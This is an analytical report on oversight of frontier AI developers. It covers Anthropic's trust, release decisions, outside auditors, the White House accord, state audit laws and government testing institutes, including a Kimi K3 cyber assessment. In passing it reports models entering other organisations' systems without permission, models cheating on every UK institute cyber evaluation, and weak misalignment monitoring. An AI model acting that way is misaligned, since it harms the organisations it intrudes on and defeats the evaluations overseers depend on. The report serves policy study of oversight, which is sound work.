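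### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose some of its directors. The Trust has places for five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It holds Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but allows it to elect and remove these directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how their number would gradually increase as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

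The trust can now elect four of the seven directors, but it does not control every shareholder vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its flotation, describes a single special share that gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Like the trust's special share, it has no economic rights.

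Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and receive pay only for their time (Stan 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). This separates them from profit more than most boards, but it doesn't remove every possible reward. In August 2026 the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He may have been an excellent trustee, but others can now see that serving as one may lead to an executive job at the company. A waiting period before trustees could join the company would reduce that incentive.

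Vacancies can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the flotation. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had opposed a launch and the other three had supported it, Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The trust had the power to fill the fourth seat, but until it did, its directors were not a majority.

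The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that they can do so with the support of employees, who have their own class of voting stock. OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board with employees' support in 2023, but without the formal procedure that Anthropic's founders would apparently have.

There is a reasonable case for such an override, because trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct a trust that had become incompetent or captured. But the people who can use the override also run the business. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain control once enough founders leave, but sees it as a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. According to loops, the trust agreement is not public, so it is hard to check exactly what protects the trustees.

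### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

The power to choose directors is a slow way to stop a model's release. If the trustees opposed a launch, they would have to persuade their directors to block it or replace them with directors who would. Anthropic describes the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. Advice can reach management in time for a launch, but management can ignore it.

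The safety framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 adds a more direct check. If the company justifies a release partly by arguing that it adds little to existing risk, both the board and the trust must approve it. The trust can therefore veto a release, but only when the company relies on that argument.

The prospectus does little to clarify the position. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Ordinary company law lets the board overrule a chief executive, but unless every major release must go to the directors, they may not learn of a disagreement until after the launch.

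In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to stop if safeguards were inadequate, whatever other developers did. The argument for dropping them is that if a careful company stops alone, its less careful rivals will carry on. Mowshowitz finds similar reasoning in the prospectus, where Anthropic agrees to have outside evaluators work inside the company but wants other measures to slow development to apply across the industry.

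This argument has some force, especially if rivals are only months behind. But if every developer waits for the others, nobody pauses. The change also makes the trust's job harder, because trustees can no longer point to a fixed promise and ask whether the company has kept it. They have to win an argument about risk, competition and timing against people who know far more about the models. The trust does not have to make public filings, so outsiders may never learn whether it supported the change.

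The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, made the change part of its case against Anthropic. On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, it published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the main complaint as being that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By November 24, the organisers counted more than 1,000 signers, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

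The prospectus supports part of this complaint. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. But the complaint is less useful as a judgement on the trust, because a company can have a good check on releases and still pursue a dangerous strategy. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is evidence against the complaint, though the company's published account of that decision does not credit the trust or the board. Anthropic has not announced that either body ever blocked a release management wanted.

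### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large US developers have simpler arrangements. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. The last three rows of the table and Anthropic's entry for late 2025 are based on the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, and the companies may have changed their procedures since.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Specific check outside management | Basis of the check |
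|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt it | Memorandum with California and a private contract |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer in late 2025; unclear from the prospectus | The trust elects most directors, and must approve certain releases itself | Company charter and safety framework |
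| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response to dangerous capabilities | None identified | Ordinary company law |
| Meta | A leadership team, members not named | None identified | Ordinary company law |
| xAI | Not defined | None identified | Ordinary company law |

Directors at any of these companies could in principle order management to hold back a model, but they would first have to decide that it was their responsibility and then ask for the evidence. At OpenAI, someone already has that responsibility and a right to the information.

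*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article by Fan and Nguyen, proposes a legally mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Companies have since promised board committees in a voluntary 2026 accord with the White House. Such a committee would be a weak check if a dominant owner could replace its members, so their terms of appointment would matter more than the committee's existence.

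### Do these structures change anything?

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, doubts that special governance structures withstand commercial pressure. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet's ordinary corporate form with Anthropic's trust and the several forms OpenAI has had. All three companies claim that AI is too important to leave to purely commercial incentives, but Lévesque argues that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. Training and running AI systems is so expensive that the companies must keep attracting investors, whatever their charters require.

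The pressure is real, but "any tension" is too strong. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, at least for a time, though each company could have earned money from its model. A weaker form of Lévesque's argument still holds, because restraint can also be good business. A model that deceives its users could drive customers away or bring regulation, and OpenAI announced its decision on Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Settling the question would take cases where a release is profitable, management wants it and an independent body refuses. Kolter's two formal requests might be such cases, and OpenAI could help by publishing the details.

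The defenders mostly make modest claims. Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but he also describes the choice of five trustees as a gamble on their character. He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The structure is at least very hard to change, since several parties would have to agree.

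OpenAI's rule on what directors may consider is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety and security, while Anthropic's must balance those interests with the interests of the people the company affects and its public mission. But Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company than most members of OpenAI's non-profit board. A stronger design would combine OpenAI's stricter rule with Anthropic's clearer separation. It would have a committee of people with no stake in the company, supported by its own technical staff, and no major model could be released without the committee's approval.

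Even that committee could stop only its own company's releases. If OpenAI's committee blocks a model because it helps with cyberattacks, a competitor without such a committee can release a similar one the following week. Jackson credits OpenAI for its decision on Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

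## Outside auditors and industry self-regulation

Unlike a company's own committee, outside auditors can hold several developers to the same standard, and their careers do not depend on a launch. But the company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides which records the auditor sees. An auditor who writes an unwelcome report may lose next year's contract to a firm known to be more lenient.

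Letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators failed badly before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the grades until the housing market collapsed and many top-rated securities turned out to contain risky mortgages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similar market is forming in AI. Developers usually decide whether to invite an evaluator and on what terms. Some evaluators have had very little time for their tests, or too little information about the model to reach a confident conclusion.

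### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The more polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test whether different incentives would make these reports more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year experiment on 473 plants.

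About half the plants, picked at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop around.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- A separate team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings, which the researchers called back-checking.
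- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they wrote down whatever number would pass. The new incentives made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the difference. The plants also polluted modestly less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the fall coming from the dirtiest plants.

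AI developers and their auditors have the same conflict of interest, so similar distortions seem likely, although they may be subtler than an invented number. The remedy is harder to apply to AI. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators can disagree about how much a model would help an attacker, and in most places no law sets a limit on that help.

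Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. If only three organisations can test a model for some danger, and two of them have recently worked for its developer, picking one at random won't achieve much.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could punish or even close them, whereas an honest report on an AI developer may never reach anyone outside the company.

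Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, and the auditor would have to explain any large differences. This would take some computing time, and the developer would need to keep old versions available. It would not require changing how developers hire auditors, although back-checks would work better if that changed too.

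### What an AI auditor needs to see

The word "audit" can mean anything from a week of questioning a chatbot to a year of examining a company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper with 47 co-authors, defines it more strictly. A third party must use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify the developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception.

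AVERI is an organisation that promotes AI auditing. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on policy research and on readiness for advanced AI. According to the paper that served as AVERI's founding framework, even the best outside assessments of AI so far lack features that are standard in older industries, including extensive use of non-public information.

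Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that can read them can train its model to answer them, deliberately or by accident. MINT describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Three Google DeepMind researchers expect this secrecy to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where the questions may be sensitive.

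In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and committed to having outside evaluators work inside their companies, with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then made a deal with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues are wary of this trend. They report early tensions over what evaluators may publish and find Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague.

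Evaluators who work inside an AI company will learn things that no outsider could, but they will also socialize with the people who built the model. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, that evaluators and developers already share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. They propose two rules that would give some protection against financial conflicts of interest, though nobody has a comparable rule for friendships. Evaluators should not assess a company in which they or their close family hold shares, and a firm that evaluates a developer should not also sell it advice on fixing the problems. The second rule comes from US law on financial auditors.

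### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gives a good idea of what outside review can achieve at present. METR checked Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers could see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report.

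Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training methods. Their main reason becomes weaker with each more capable model, whereas strong evidence that the safeguards work might still be useful a year later.

The reviewers found the conclusion much more convincing than the argument for it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk. An audit that reported only a pass would have left out both points, which are more useful to a board than the pass.

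The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reviewer who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic. It is to Anthropic's credit that such a critical review appeared. But the review was advisory, and METR could not make Anthropic improve its monitoring. A less confident developer might also have preferred a less candid reviewer.

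### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised at the White House to submit to outside audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because President Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

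1. **Controls.** Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack into systems or otherwise enter them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
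3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and see to it that the company deals with the problems.

This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The point about hacking clearly arose because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during testing.

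The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

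The four promises originally had no dates. On December 3 the White House published some dates, after its AI task force met with the companies. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
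| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

Somewhat oddly, companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors will apply, which each company writes for itself. An auditor hired early could help make the standards stricter, but would then be checking the company against rules it had helped to draft. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December date by hiring a firm of its choice for a narrow job, and then let the work run as long as it likes.

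The four points also leave much to the companies' judgement, including who counts as independent and whether anyone outside will read the auditor's report. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece with a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business.

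In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Some liability may come without new rules, since OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face.

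The accord would still change some of these companies if they kept to it. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison a year earlier, neither xAI's framework nor Meta's mentioned an audit. The accord's dates also make it easy to spot a company without an auditor, because anyone can ask for the auditor's name in January. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important.

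### Private verifiers with a public licence

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposes a way to make private checking answerable to the public. Clark worked on policy at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar. In their scheme, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to meet it. Every company in the market must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, which a government department might be too slow or too short of experts to invent.

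Private regulators might also compete by going easy on the companies that hire them, as the credit rating agencies did. The government therefore monitors their results and can withdraw their licences. This should work reasonably well for car crashes, which happen often enough to show how well a regulator is doing. It is less suited to a catastrophic cyberattack, because the government may see no results until an attack has happened, and withdrawing the licence then would be too late to prevent it.

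Independent verification organisations (IVOs) come from the same line of thinking but have a narrower role. They check whether an AI system meets requirements that someone else has set. Several US states have passed laws on IVOs or AI auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues list these alongside bills still pending in October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What it does | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
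| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Pilot with up to five IVOs; companies can use a successful verification as evidence in civil cases | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
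| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | The attorney general would license IVOs | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice-yearly audits of frontier models by federally licensed IVOs; would override some state laws | Frontier developers |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessment every six months by IVOs with a Commerce Department licence | Yes, if they are very large frontier developers |

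Illinois has the only enacted law in the table that requires developers to be audited. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and they must publish summaries, as MINT reports. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. Under California's law, an agency will decide that, but developers do not have to hire the auditors it approves, so the two laws together would make a fairly complete scheme.

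Kalkar and colleagues think most of these measures are too narrow because they focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which, they say, the government would act only on an imminent risk of an AI-enabled disaster that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A school that buys an AI tutor, or an employer that uses a model to screen applicants, would learn little from an audit against that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want IVOs to evaluate AI in particular uses. The same model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

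The authors are right that a general certificate for a model would mislead people. A finding should cover only a stated version and use, and each new version should be evaluated again. However, the authors work for organisations in the evaluation business, and their approach would greatly enlarge the market for evaluators. It would also spread a few experts over a very large number of products. While experts are scarce, it seems sensible to start with irreversible harms, provided the law leaves room to add other uses later.

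On access, they propose that before testing begins, an IVO write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. A separate oversight body, which need not be part of government, would check that these requests are proportionate. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator with binding powers would settle the dispute. This would be a big improvement on the current situation, in which a developer can refuse access.

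Under this proposal, an IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and that would count as a proper result. Otherwise, a company could improve its chances of a favorable finding by withholding the most damaging evidence. Auditors can face the same problem outside frontier AI companies. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for data about its algorithm, and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records when they asked.

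Their funding proposal comes closest to the Gujarat design. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose the IVO and pay it. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a skill, but could not pick one it preferred. The IVO would earn its fee by completing agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for finding more faults. The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests, which would serve as back-checks.

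Parts of this have precedents. US public companies pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews. Britain's financial regulator can order a bank to pay for an independent expert review. The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board is a weaker precedent, because it depends on Meta being willing to add more money.

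An IVO's findings would be evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, who would decide how to act on them. The IVO itself could not block a release. Standards bodies such as ISO would set the requirements, and the oversight body would license the IVOs and review their work. Separating these roles is sound in principle, but besides the IVOs themselves it requires a licensing body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, certifiers for individual evaluators and institutions that test whether the evaluators' methods work. Most of these do not exist or have no mandate for AI. For half a dozen frontier developers, a government might find it simpler to do some of the testing itself.

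The evaluators' methods may be the slowest part to build. A regulator can confirm that a firm has skilled staff and owns no shares in its client before licensing it, but a licence can't make an unreliable test reliable. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers phase in requirements as methods improve, and that IVOs say plainly when no good method exists. METR did something similar when it admitted doubts about its own methods. A company that sells verification will find it harder to tell a paying customer, or the fund that might hire it again, that it can't yet answer the question with the tests it has.

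### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Some of the largest developers would rather set up part of this oversight themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. On September 15 OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

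The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They decided to continue without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

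The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could matter most, now that six companies need auditors at short notice. But it would also make the answer to Desai's question awkward, because developers would both hire the auditors and run the organisation that decides who is fit to audit them. The authority's founders have not said what it could do to a member that ignored its standards.

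The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its member firms and inspects the firms. Its funding comes mainly from their fees, but it can still fine, suspend or expel them.

But FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that approves most of its rule changes, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Federal law also requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The present plan for the AI authority copies FINRA's funding and structure but not the law that gives FINRA its power, so a developer could leave the authority and keep selling its models.

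Public supervision does not guarantee that an industry self-regulator will do its job well. The SEC oversees FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, yet in 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board found that its examiners had missed repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, a financier who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud. An AI authority would have to judge a technology that changes much faster than brokerage, and no higher body would check its work.

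Smaller developers have a different worry, that safety rules will favor their larger competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. The concern is reasonable because the same audit would take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If the authority required a $5 million audit, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. The founders might sincerely think the audit necessary and still welcome its effect on competitors.

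Lawmakers can easily reduce this burden by exempting small companies, as Illinois does. The authority could do the same, or charge fees on a sliding scale. Neither would help a small company whose model is as dangerous as a large one's, because the model would need the same tests. For such companies, the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would be fairer than billing each company separately. Giving small developers and independent experts seats on the governing board would also help address Gomez's question about who writes the rules.

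The founders could also set the standards too low by agreeing to require only what their own companies already do. One discouraging example is Responsible Care, a programme that US chemical companies started after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal, India. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental record more slowly than companies outside the programme. They attributed this to the lack of explicit sanctions, which allowed companies to benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work.

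Supporters of the authority have some good replies. Hassabis expects that the funding will have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because top researchers and large-scale tests are expensive. The developers have the people and computers now, while Congress remains deadlocked and the president opposes new rules. The developers also share an interest in preventing disasters, since an accident at one company could bring harsh regulation for all. A modest standard in place in early 2027 may do more good than a strict law that never passes, and legislators could later adopt the standard.

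Legislators may treat a working private authority as a reason to do nothing, and its members would have an incentive to encourage that. The lack of public supervision could also limit what the authority can do. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, and the SEC's supervision gives FINRA some protection that a purely private group would lack. The authority might therefore find it hardest to act when several developers are close to releasing the same dangerous capability and none wants to be the only one to wait, which is when outsiders would most want it to act.

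## Government institutes that test models

A government can also test advanced models with its own staff and computers, through a technical body called an AI safety institute. The institute reports its findings to ministers, developers and sometimes the public, but it usually has no power to make rules or stop a release. Taxpayers fund it, so a developer can't punish an unwelcome report by withholding future fees, as it could with a private auditor, but the developer can still refuse to hand over its next model.

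### The first three institutes

The UK and the US announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical bodies inside government that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and could not regulate. They mainly evaluated models, for example to see whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also did research to improve the tests, worked on standards, and connected their governments with companies and with each other.

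The narrow mandate had a practical reason. A medical regulator is usually better placed than an AI institute to judge hospital software. But the most advanced models were changing quickly and governments knew little about them, so Araujo and colleagues saw a benefit in one specialist body that could catch up.

The institutes differed widely in funding and staff from the start. The UK's grew out of a taskforce the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and it soon had dozens of researchers. In 2024, the US institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million. Canada, France and Singapore had set up similar bodies by then. The EU's AI Office planned to do some of the same testing, but it was also a regulator with a much broader job.

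Critics complained that the institutes neglected subjects such as bias or national competitiveness and duplicated the work of standards bodies. They also worried that the institutes were too close to industry to be impartial.

### What became of them

The UK and US institutes have both dropped the word "safety" from their names. The US institute's budget is about one-eighth of the UK's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The budgets in the table come from the same report, and the US staff figure comes from CNN.

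| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | About 30 in total in 2026 |
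| Developers it works with | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | The same four and xAI |

The UK's Labour government chose the new name in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work has stayed broader than this suggests. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes studies of how well chatbots persuade people, whether models flatter their users, and whether models would sabotage safety research. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects of a £27 million programme on alignment. A Conservative government founded the institute, and it has survived the change to Labour fairly well.

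The US institute changed more. In February 2025, when its supporters feared deep cuts, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that abolishing it would not make US companies more competitive. The Trump administration kept the institute, but in June renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new priorities. It took its present name after the president ordered the use of the term "super intelligence".

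According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre still leads unclassified tests for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also compares American and foreign AI, looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and represents the US against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In a March 2026 presentation, the first focus area listed was supporting AI adoption throughout the US economy (NIST, 2026).

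This gives the centre a conflict of interest that the original design avoided, because a bad test result makes a product harder to promote. The US had the same problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974.

Japan's institute has attracted less attention. It publishes guidance for organisations that use AI, including a guide to handling incidents. Other countries have also set up institutes, and the UK institute has signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart. The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name. UK AISI reported in its review of 2025 that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

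### How an institute tests a model

An institute usually gets a model before release through a voluntary agreement with the developer. The US centre made such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have since been renegotiated to reflect the new administration's instructions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

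Developers often supply a version of the model with weakened or missing safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The tests can run on classified systems, which lets officials use secret knowledge about weapons that no private auditor could lawfully see.

The evaluators then give the model tasks. For cyber risks, they might put it in a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses, and see how far it gets. The results depend a good deal on the set-up. The UK institute has found that a model can do more with more computing power, so a test that tightly limits it may understate the danger. In July 2026 the institute also reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may make a model look better at hacking than it is.

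The developer and parts of the government receive the findings. In the US, experts from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public learns much less. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models over two years, the UK institute wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

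If the institute finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but the developer thinks its filters are good enough, they can discuss the method and run more tests. If they still disagree, the developer can release the model anyway. NIST's description of the US agreements refers only to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no procedure for settling disputes. The institute has no legal powers of its own, though officials could take the finding to someone who does.

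### An example: Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. It planned to publish the weights by July 27, which would let anyone download the model. The UK and US institutes tested the model's cyber capabilities and published the results on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models had to turn each flaw into a working attack and earned credit for each stage they reached. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

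The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes also listed ways in which the simulation was easier than real life, such as that no one defended the network.

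These findings are useful and more specific than most of what companies publish about their own models, but they are rough. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the true success rate. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited the institutes to some of their tests.

The timing is a bigger limitation. The institutes finished after the model was on the market and four days before the deadline for publishing the weights. They had no agreement that let them test it earlier and no power to delay publication of the weights. Nobody could therefore use the report to change the release, though a bank could use it to prepare its defences.

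### The UK institute's own incident

Testing a dangerous model is itself risky. A few days after the Kimi K3 report, the UK institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine cyber test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) frankly explains what had happened.

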